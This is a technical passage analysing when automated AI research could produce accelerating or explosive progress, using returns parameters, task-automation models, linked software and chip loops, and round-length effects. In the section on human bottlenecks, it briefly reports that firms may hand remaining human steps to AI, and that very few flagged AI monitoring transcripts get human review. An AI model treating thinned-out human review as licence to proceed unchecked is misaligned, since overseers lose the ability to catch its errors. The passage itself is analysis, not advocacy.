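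These conditions describe the long run. Before then, progress can speed up a great deal just because AI is taking over tasks, even if efficiency returns are too low to sustain the speed-up.

In the next example, AI can do half the tasks at the start and AI labour is 1,000 times the human staff. A is measured by running efficiency, so η is 1. The example also sets λ = 0.6, σ = 0.61 and μ = 1.26. The third column uses β = 0.56, which gives roughly Tadepalli's central estimates for efficiency and capability returns. The last column uses β = 0.75, which lowers efficiency returns to 0.8 and capability returns to 2.6.

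| Gain in running efficiency | Human-only share of work | Pace, efficiency returns 1.07 | Pace, efficiency returns 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 2.7% | 13 | 8 |
| 100-fold | 0.15% | 26 | 11 |
| 10,000-fold | 0.0004% | 32 | 5.5 |
| 1 million-fold | almost none | 38 | 2.8 |

In both cases, progress becomes about ten times faster as the human share falls. After that, the pace rises only slowly in the third column and falls in the last. This is a gradual version of the burst that follows sudden automation. A company in the last column would see progress accelerate for several years during its first hundredfold gain, then slow down.

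The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic fits either column.

### Estimating efficiency returns

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns with the balanced-growth shortcut, dividing the growth rate of running efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Running efficiency grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold annually) and research input at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), which gives a return of 1.07.

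The figure for research input comes from the growth of staff at leading AI companies since late 2022. The figure for running efficiency is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely.

| Evidence | Growth per year | Weight | Efficiency returns if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing hardware gains | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
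| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in training language models that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running models, which is the right kind of evidence, but they inferred it from the prices of a small set of open models over a short period. The other estimates measure computation directly and cover about a decade, but the computation they measure is for training models, not running them.

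The lowest figure, 0.10, also comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They attribute 2,700-fold of the 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, and only 2.6-fold to changes that help equally at any scale. If most future gains also required larger training runs, they would largely stop when the supply of chips stopped growing, and efficiency returns would be far below 1. However, new methods could still bring large gains at today's scale, so 0.10 is an extreme reading of this result.

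The weights matter because the average is so close to the threshold. Giving all four estimates equal weight would lower efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.92.

Changing the definition of research input can matter more. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 percent a year, which would put efficiency returns above 4. A broader measure that includes compute for experiments grew at 1.15 a year, which would put returns at 0.80. The growth rates also cover different periods, since the staff figure starts in late 2022 and the cost data run from April 2024 to November 2025. The same shortcut greatly overstated r for Stockfish.

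### From task lengths to the human share

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the human-only share shrinks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50 percent probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's tasks, the longest horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

The calculation measures difficulty by task length and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. A ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task, so the human-only share is the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon.

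The last quantity needed is how quickly this share falls as the horizon grows. Tadepalli assumes that above four hours, task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). A higher k means less of the work is in very long tasks. METR's tasks give an estimate of 1.31 for k, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work, however long the horizon already is.

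At that rate, the human-only share would shrink about 12-fold a year. But growing training compute caused part of the increase in time horizons, and only the contribution of software, estimated at 46 percent, would continue with compute fixed. The human-only share would then shrink about 3-fold a year. In the formula, g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon, s is the contribution of software and g_R is the growth rate of research input:

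capability returns = k s g_h/((1−σ) g_R)

With k = 1.31, s = 0.46, g_h = 1.93, σ = 0.61 and g_R = 0.86, the result is about 3.45, well above the threshold. The central estimates therefore meet both conditions, though they only barely meet the efficiency condition.

### What the simulation shows about the threshold

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of the six inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence.

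| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability returns is much lower than the central estimate because the central values of k and σ are near the top of their ranges. For instance, half the draws have a σ below about 0.42, and a lower σ makes the human-only tasks a tighter constraint.

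Both conditions hold in 49 percent of draws. In another 37 percent, AI takes over tasks fast enough but efficiency returns are too low. In 7 percent, efficiency returns are high enough but AI takes over tasks too slowly, and neither condition holds in the remaining 7 percent. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws.

The growth rate of running efficiency accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove 24 percent of it. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

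The 49 percent is the share of draws from chosen input ranges that meet the conditions, not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli warns that data this noisy, from historical AI development, can't support a precise probability, which would also have to account for everything the model omits. Typical efficiency returns are so close to 1 that modest choices about the inputs change the result substantially. With the same spread but equal weights on the four efficiency estimates, the efficiency condition would hold in about 42 percent of draws instead of 56. With only the estimate based on running costs, it would hold in about 76 percent.

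Meeting the conditions would not necessarily mean dramatic acceleration either. If the smaller returns are 1.07, cumulative research would have to grow by about 14 orders of magnitude for the long-run feedback alone to make progress ten times as fast. Only draws with returns well above 1, or in which automating tasks has already produced a large jump, matter for an explosion in the ordinary sense.

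Tadepalli also concludes that a regulator who wants to prevent an explosion should slow efficiency gains rather than capability gains. Lowering efficiency returns by about 6 percent would be enough at the central estimate, but a 60 percent reduction would be needed at the upper end of the interval. The advice to target efficiency is sounder than any particular figure for how much to slow it.

### The missing long tasks

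The high estimate of capability returns depends on a few long tasks. Of the 96 tasks in the sample, only 15 took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's collection contains 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions, and Tadepalli leaves out the rest.

The estimate of k rises with the cutoff for the tail, from 0.52 for tasks above one hour to 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four. If task lengths followed a Pareto distribution throughout, these values would be similar. The rise could mean that long tasks really are rare, or that some are missing from the data.

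The fitted curve implies that only about 0.6 percent of research work consists of tasks that would take a person more than 160 hours, or one working month. That seems low for a field where major projects take months, although much of a long project may consist of short tasks. If k were 0.52 and the share of work in tasks longer than four hours stayed the same, the figure would be 11 percent.

If everything else stays at its central value, capability returns remain above 1 as long as k is above 0.38. At k = 0.52 they are about 1.4, but if σ is also 0.4 instead of 0.61, they fall to 0.9. No direct estimate of σ exists for human and AI researchers, and 0.61 comes from a model of the wider economy. Human-only tasks could become the tighter constraint without an extreme combination of errors.

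### Whether the growth rates stay constant

Dividing growth rates estimates returns correctly only if efficiency, capability and research input have been growing steadily. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its capabilities index began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40 percent faster that October. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

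Tadepalli uses the faster recent trend because it covers the period in which companies have applied advanced AI to research. With the 2019 to 2025 doubling time of 196 days, capability returns would be about 2.3, still well above 1. It is harder to tell whether a burst of progress from one new method is any guide to the next thousandfold gain. The model requires μ and η to stay constant at every level of technology, even as the human-only share falls to a tiny fraction of a percent.

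### Benchmark tasks and real research

METR's tasks are cleaner than most research because they have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and need little outside context. METR rates each task on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals, and the average task has 3.2 of them. Lorica notes a similar weakness in the evidence on Anthropic's acceleration, much of which comes from tasks with clear answers.

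The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days. If AI could do every task shorter than its time horizon, it would have completed many of these. The choice of a 50 percent success rate matters less, since horizons at 80 percent have doubled just as fast.

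Anthropic's index offers a rough comparison with real work. Anthropic sorted research and development into 378 task categories, weighted by the time people spend on them, and rated how far AI had automated each one. According to IT之家, the index drew on about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude researched how people carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic did not publish the ratings for individual tasks, so Tadepalli could not use them.

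By this index, the share of work that AI did not lead fell by about a quarter in the six months to August 2026. The central estimates for time horizons and task lengths imply a fall of 72 percent over the same period. If human-only work shrank at the slower rate, capability returns would be about 0.8.

This comparison could easily mislead because even rapid automation removes only a small proportion of the human share at first, and because the Pareto distribution applies only to long tasks. The result also depends on what counts as automated. In August, AI at least collaborated on over 90 percent of the work but did none of it with full autonomy, so α could be anything from zero to above 0.9. Repeating the measurement over several years with the same definition would be a better test than any extrapolation from benchmarks.

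### Experiments and superhuman judgement

In Tadepalli's model, chips only run automated researchers. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which may be one of the largest obstacles to an explosion. Counting it as a research input lowers efficiency returns to 0.80, as noted above. If experimental compute then stops growing and accounts for two-thirds of research input in the multiplicative form, returns fall to a third of that, or about 0.27. The draws with the fastest efficiency growth could still be above 1 after the first correction, but very few would be after the second.

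The model also omits ability beyond the human level, which is an omission in the other direction. It defines capability as the share of human tasks that AI can do, so an AI system that chose research directions far better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. The data on running costs at a fixed test score would miss the gain. Tadepalli acknowledges that this excludes the route the AI Futures Project considers most important, in which research taste far above the human level drives the acceleration.

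### Work that stays with people

The assumption that α approaches 1 faces a more basic objection. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commenting on Anthropic's index, expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. If so, automating every task on a list would still leave a human bottleneck.

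Narayanan points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams deliver software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and the benefit to users remains unclear. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

In the model, permanent human work makes μ fall to zero, which rules out endless acceleration but still allows a large burst. If people must always do 5 percent of the work, research input can rise at most 20-fold at σ = 0 but about 2,200-fold at σ = 0.61. At λ = 0.6, research can then go up to 6 times as fast in the first case and 100 times in the second, before rising difficulty slows it. How well other work can substitute for human work therefore matters as much as whether some human work remains.

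Competition gives companies a reason to remove these steps. Pistillo and colleagues argue that as the rest of the process gets faster, each remaining human step slows the process more, so companies will eventually hand it to AI. A company can do that before AI is good at the step. Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 100,000 transcripts each week, and people reviewed about 50 of them. Such choices reduce the time spent waiting for people, but if the AI does the work worse, research input may not rise as much as the model predicts.

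Chan and colleagues note that there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would limit progress. A company could gather some by recording how long projects wait for human decisions and testing whether removing a particular kind of decision gets research finished sooner or only moves the delay to the next human step.

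## Condition when several feedback loops are linked

Better software can speed up research in several ways at once, for example by supplying more researchers and by letting each chip run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues give a rule that combines any number of such effects. With a small extension, the rule also covers research that improves the chips themselves.

### Adding up the loops

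The elasticity of one quantity with respect to another is the percentage by which the first changes when the second rises by 1 percent and everything else stays the same. Several of the exponents used so far are elasticities. For instance, if λ is 0.6, 1 percent more research input raises the pace of progress by 0.6 percent.

The condition depends on how much a 1 percent rise in software efficiency, A, changes dA/dt, the amount by which A improves per unit of time. Each causal path from A to dA/dt contributes the product of the elasticities along it, and the total effect is the sum over all the paths. If the total is above 1, dA/dt rises by more than 1 percent, so the growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, goes up and progress keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows.

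Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by A gives

dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) E^λ

Two paths lead from A to dA/dt in the basic model. The direct one has an elasticity of 1 − β. The other goes through research input: 1 percent more A provides 1 percent more E, which raises dA/dt by λ percent. Progress therefore accelerates if

1 − β + λ > 1

which is Ord's version of the condition r > 1.

The rule is more useful when there are more paths. In the next example, λ is 0.6, β is 0.5, and compute for experiments has an exponent of p = 0.4 in research input. Each doubling of A also increases the experimental work a chip can do by half a doubling (ψ = 0.5).

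| Path from A to dA/dt | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 − 0.5 | 0.50 |
| More automated researchers | 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 |
| More experiments from each chip | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Total | | 0.98 |

Progress slows very slightly. Without the last path the total would be 0.86, and with ψ at 0.6 it would be just above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues treat the capabilities of AI models as a step between software and research, because better software produces more capable models as well as more copies. They doubt that anyone knows the formula for how people, AI systems and experiments combine to produce progress. But applying the rule requires only the elasticity at the current point, which researchers may be able to measure without the formula.

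### Why acceleration can stop

Elasticities can change over time, so a total above 1 shows only that progress is accelerating now. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" because AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others.

Suppose training a model involves two processes, and AI can help improve only one, which at first uses 80 percent of the computation. A 1 percent gain in that process's efficiency then raises overall efficiency by 0.8 percent. As the process becomes more efficient, it uses a smaller share of the computation, so further gains raise overall efficiency by less. In the table, λ is assumed to be 1 and β to be 0.5, which would make r equal to 2 if AI could improve both processes.

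| Gain in the process AI can improve | Its share of computation | Gain in overall efficiency | Total elasticity for that process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | none | 1.30 |
| 4-fold | 50% | 2.5-fold | 1.00 |
| 10-fold | 29% | 3.6-fold | 0.79 |
| 100-fold | 4% | 4.8-fold | 0.54 |

Improvement in the process accelerates until the process is four times as efficient. Growth in overall efficiency stops accelerating much sooner, after a gain of 25 percent, because it also depends directly on the shrinking share in the second column. Overall efficiency can never improve more than fivefold unless the other process improves too.

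A low ceiling has a similar effect. If programs already run at half the hardware's maximum speed, they can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making finished models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

Some evidence suggests that elasticities fall quickly. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1 percent of speedup, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. However, this result is for a single run with a given model, and a better model might find improvements the earlier one missed.

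### The 15 percent threshold

To apply their rule to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three numbers:

r × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × (effect of software on capabilities) > 1

The last two numbers multiply to give the conversion exponent η, so this is the condition ηr > 1 with η split into two measurable steps. To measure capabilities, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

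Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because software efficiency has tripled each year, and research staff and computing power have also grown about threefold a year. To estimate how software affects capabilities, they use the slope of the index against training compute, assuming that better software raises capabilities as much as an equal proportional increase in compute. The slope is about 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase in compute, or 4.5 points per doubling.

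When r is 1, progress accelerates if doubling software efficiency more than doubles research effort. A doubling adds 4.5 points, so each point must increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

The comparison estimate of 9 percent per point comes from the period since coding agents appeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, scores 16 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only 48 percent, so η is about 0.56.

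Changing the units of the index would not affect the conclusion. Doubling the number of points between models would halve both percentages, from 15 to 7.5 and from 9 to 4.5.

### How firm the two figures are

The threshold depends heavily on r, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of software progress that would change it. The table keeps their other assumptions unchanged.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | Research gain needed per point |
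|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training at small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (training at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (including later improvements) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (a higher estimate including later improvements) | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the last estimate, 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know what share of spending it represents.

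The slope of 6.5 is uncertain too. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, this slope implies that the best models gain about 17 points a year. Epoch AI reports 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024, and only 6 for other models. A slope that fits 14 points a year would raise the threshold to about 19 percent.

The fourfold gain behind the 9 percent is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Staff at one company estimated it themselves, and the calculation combines this gain, taken from documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, with a score for Opus 4.8. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would mean 2 to 4 percent per point. Research effort also rises less than proportionally with staff productivity if experiments need compute. If labour has an exponent of one third,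 a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only 59 percent, or about 3 percent per point.

But 9 percent is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising. If staff had become only 1.2 times as productive over the first eight points, their productivity would have risen from 1.2 to 4 times its original level over the other eight, or 15 percent per point. The current value could therefore be at the threshold even though the average is well below it, assuming the fourfold figure is accurate.

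The threshold would be hard to check one model at a time. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Opus 4.8, which they place one point above Opus 4.7. On Epoch AI's figures the gap is 1.8 points, so the required gain in research productivity would be about 30 percent instead of 15. The 90 percent interval for each score extends about two points either way, so the two intervals overlap.

In a research note for METR, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The comparison of 9 with 15 is weak evidence that the feedback was too small on average, and it is little help in predicting how soon that might change. Giving researchers models of different capability and measuring how much more research they complete would produce a better estimate.

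### Narrow and broad capabilities

The feedback loop requires AI systems to get better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve software, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities appear in the condition for accelerating software efficiency.

Even then, broad capabilities could fail to accelerate. Suppose that each 1 percent gain in A raises the growth rate of A by 0.1 percent but makes broad capabilities 0.2 percent less responsive to further gains. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by about 0.1 percent with each such gain. This could happen if broad capabilities depended on data that better algorithms can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues consider acceleration in narrow capabilities only to be more likely in the near term, with fast progress in programming,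 mathematics and other work that is easy to check.

The distinction also complicates the calibration, because the Epoch index measures general capability. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. If companies trained models specifically for AI research, research productivity could rise a lot while the index barely moved. The gain in research productivity per index point would then exceed 15 percent, but the slope of 6.5 would no longer describe how software affects AI research ability.

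### When chips improve as well

So far the chips have stayed the same. Now suppose that AI systems also do all the research on chip technology, and that the company replaces its chips with better ones while keeping their number constant. Let Q be the computation that one chip performs. Research labour is then proportional to software efficiency times hardware efficiency:

L = cAQ

where c is now constant because the number of chips is. If both fields use this labour, each has its own idea production function:

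(dA/dt)/A = θ_s A^(−β_s) (cAQ)^λ_s

(dQ/dt)/Q = θ_h Q^(−β_h) (cAQ)^λ_h

The subscripts s and h stand for software and hardware, and each field has its own returns parameter, r_s = λ_s/β_s and r_h = λ_h/β_h.

The threshold is the case in which both fields can grow at constant rates. Let g be the growth rate of research labour, which equals the growth rate of A plus that of Q. As with a growing human staff, software efficiency then grows at r_s × g and hardware efficiency at r_h × g. Together they supply labour growth of (r_s + r_h)g. If this is more than g, the two fields supply more labour than steady growth requires, so progress accelerates. The condition is

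r_s + r_h > 1

Returns of 0.8 in software and 0.3 in hardware are enough together for research to accelerate itself, although neither is enough alone. One percent more research labour eventually raises software efficiency by 0.8 percent and hardware efficiency by 0.3 percent, which provides 1.1 percent more labour.

A sum of 1.1 produces only a gradual acceleration. If λ is 0.6 in both fields, the long-run solution reaches ten times its starting pace after software has improved by 13.3 orders of magnitude and hardware by 5. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) guess that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude and chip technology by about 6 before reaching physical limits. The tenfold acceleration would therefore require nearly all of the improvement they think is possible.

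However, 0.3 is probably too pessimistic for hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill report that historically each doubling of all inputs to hardware research produced about five doublings in computation per dollar. The figure would be lower if only research labour doubled, and lower still as chips approached physical limits, but they expect it to remain above 1. They put the chance of acceleration at about 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for chip technology alone and 75 percent for the two together. These estimates are subjective and do not account for obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

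### Spillovers between fields

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this example to an economy with many research sectors. Research in one sector can make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. The example above is a special case with two sectors, full automation and no economic loop.

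The general test uses a matrix that shows how strongly each accumulating quantity speeds up the growth of every other one. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1. In the example with returns of 0.8 and 0.3, and λ of 0.6 in both fields, the eigenvalue is 1.09.

A spillover can raise the total even if returns within each field stay the same. For example, better software might let chip designers simulate designs faster, in addition to supplying more designers. If each 1 percent of software progress directly raised hardware efficiency by ω percent in the long run, the condition would become r_s + r_h + ωr_s > 1.

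Hardware can help software research in the same way, because better chips run more experiments. If compute for experiments has the exponent p in software research and chip research needs labour alone, the condition is

r_h + (1 − p)r_s + p r_s r_h > 1

The last term is the contribution of better chips through experiments. The next table applies each variant to the same two returns. Its bottom row covers the case where chip research is limited in how much AI labour it can use, so doubling the labour gives only half a doubling of usable input.

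| Assumption | Total at r_s = 0.8, r_h = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Chips do not improve | 0.80 |
| Both fields improve | 1.10 |
| Software also helps chip research directly, ω = 0.2 | 1.26 |
| Software research needs compute for experiments, p = 0.4 | 0.88 |
| Chip research can use only part of the extra labour | 0.95 |

Small changes in the links between fields therefore matter as much as small changes in returns. At p = 0.4, hardware returns would have to be at least 0.39, instead of 0.2, to make up for software's need for experiments.

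Better chips would also allow software gains that appear only in larger training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many algorithms of this kind because compute was growing. Researchers with a fixed supply might instead look for algorithms that work well in small runs.

### Money and partial automation

In the economic loop, more capable AI raises output or revenue, which funds investment in more chips, data and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is already happening at the scale of a single company, though outside investors fund much of the spending. The loop's strength across the whole economy is much less clear. They cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

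In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their paper for economists, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production, because returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

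In their simulation, software research is fully automated, other sectors are 5 percent automated, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The two-field example helps explain how such a small share can matter. If 5 percent of chip research is automated and the tasks combine multiplicatively, 1 percent more AI labour raises chip research input by 0.05 percent. With hardware returns of 5, this adds 0.25 to the total, so a software return of 0.8 would become a total of 1.05.

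These low figures depend on the multiplicative form. If tasks are harder to substitute, growth tails off, an effect that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call "endogenous dampening". They find that growth can still be explosive if new tasks are automated fast enough to offset this.

In the two-field example, suppose software research is fully automated but people still do a shrinking share of chip research. In Tadepalli's task model, the ceiling set by human work doubles each time the human-only share falls by a factor of 2^(1−σ). With returns of 0.8 in software and 0.3 in chips, the ceiling must rise by at least two thirds of a doubling for each doubling of AI labour, because 0.8 + 0.3 × 2/3 equals 1. At σ = 0.61, each doubling of AI labour must therefore remove at least 17 percent of the remaining human-only work in chip research. If tasks cannot replace each other at all (σ = 0), the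 figure is 37 percent.

If automation of chip research never replaced that last human work, the ceiling would stop rising. Hardware would eventually contribute nothing to the total, leaving only software's own return of 0.8.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee the six-year result either. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues caution that growth just above the threshold could take many decades to become dramatic, and that the six-year calculation leaves out such bottlenecks.

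### What changes when compute is no longer fixed

A feedback loop that needs better chips would probably be much less sudden than a software intelligence explosion. The equation L = cAQ assumes that every chip the company owns improves as soon as researchers find a better design. In reality, the company must keep using its old chips until factories have made new ones.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* roughly estimates this delay. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but in early 2025 they would have needed about a year to produce as many chips as already existed, compared with about three months to train a new leading AI model.

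With returns of 0.8 for software and 0.3 for hardware, progress depends on the slower part of the loop. Each doubling of hardware efficiency eventually brings four doublings of software efficiency, as it does when compute grows at an outside rate. Research labour has then doubled five times, which is enough for another 1.5 doublings of hardware efficiency. The loop as a whole therefore accelerates, but the company has to wait for new chips in every round. Between deliveries, its software progress slows, as it does whenever r is below 1 and compute is fixed.

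Chip research will probably also be automated later than AI research. It involves more varied tasks, physical experiments and specialised knowledge that people pass on in person, and much of it takes place at chip designers, manufacturers and equipment makers rather than AI companies. Until those firms automate their research, only software's return of 0.8 counts, and by the time they do, the burst from automating software research may have faded. In the earlier example with an initial speedup of 8, that burst lasted 38 months.

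## Condition when each round of research takes time

A software feedback loop has delays, even though it does not have to wait for factories as a hardware loop does. The basic model assumes that an improved system starts work at once, but a company must first build, train and test it. Ord calls the length of one full round the generation time. The generation time does not change the threshold for acceleration, but it largely determines what happens above that threshold.

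### A test for reaching infinity

In the basic model, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this follows from the form of the equation, which makes dA/dt proportional to a power of A. The more general equation is dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from A₀ to infinity takes

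t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, the curve has a singularity at the date t*, meaning that A passes every finite level before then. When f(A) = kA^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β as before, the integral is finite for every positive ε and gives the same date as the closed-form solution.

Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. Its growth rate, log A, rises with every gain in A, so growth accelerates for ever. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite. The solution is

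A = A₀^(e^t)

Starting from 2, A is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. The first three doublings take 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 units. Later doublings keep getting shorter, but not fast enough for their total time to stay finite. In the basic model's terms, r is always above 1 but falls towards 1 as A grows.

Ord suggests that this equation could arise if AI researchers learn a little from each other, so that each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of their number, A. Their total contribution is then proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same equation because it avoids infinity. The case is fragile, however, because raising the logarithm to the power 1.1 brings the singularity back. Ord accepts that duplicated work or rising difficulty could easily push growth out of this narrow range.

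### Separate rounds

Growth without a singularity stops being a special case once research happens in separate rounds. Take dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1. Its solution, 1/(1 − t), is infinite at t = 1. The version with rounds is

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

which gives 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The numbers soon become enormous, but every one is finite. No other choice of f changes this, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount.

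| Time | Continuous | Rounds of length 1 | Rounds of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 1 | no finite value | 2 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 | | 2 | 16,000 |
| 2 | | 6 | more than 10^103 |

In the last column, each round is a tenth as long, so it adds a tenth of A². The curve has no singularity, but soon after t = 1 it exceeds any physically meaningful value. The time each round takes therefore delays the explosion only slightly if rounds are short, but changes it completely if they are long.

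Rounds can also get shorter as AI systems improve. Ord proves that growth then has a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up without bound. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, but 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite sum, even though they also approach zero. The improvements don't need to get larger, since adding 1 to A in every round is enough to make their total grow without bound.

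Exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies A by 2^A, but the nth round takes 1/n units of time, so there is no singularity. In another, the nth round adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, so there is a singularity.

The same examples show that the distinction can matter little in practice. Suppose the first round takes a month and A starts at 1. The first example has no singularity, but it is the greater concern for sudden gains in capability, because A has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two months. In the second, A becomes infinite after a little over eight years, but the first million rounds take more than a year and add only about 14 to A.

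### Solomonoff's series with a minimum round

Ord illustrates shrinking generation times with a simplified version of an argument from the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose AI systems do the research that makes computers faster. Each time computing speed doubles, they also think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, for a total of four years.

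Solomonoff's own model is continuous and less abrupt. The cost of computing at first halves every four years, and steady spending on machines enlarges the community of computer scientists, which speeds up the halving. In the main example, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and concluded only that the community could very likely grow at least 100-fold in that time.

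The simplified series concerns hardware and assumes that improvements never get harder to find, so it is not a forecast for software. It does show what a minimum time per round would change. In the next table, that minimum is one month.

| Doubling | Length, no minimum | Finished after | Length, one-month minimum | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
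| 3rd | 6 months | 42 months | 6 months | 42 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 46.5 months | 1.5 months | 46.5 months |
| 6th | 23 days | 47.3 months | 1 month | 47.5 months |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 47.95 months | 1 month | 51.5 months |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 48 months | 1 month | 61.5 months |
| Infinitely many | | 48 months | | never |

The two paths are identical until speed has risen 32-fold. After that, the path with a minimum becomes an ordinary exponential, growing about 4,000-fold a year. It reaches a millionfold improvement a little over a year later than the original path. With a three-month minimum, the delay would be almost four years.

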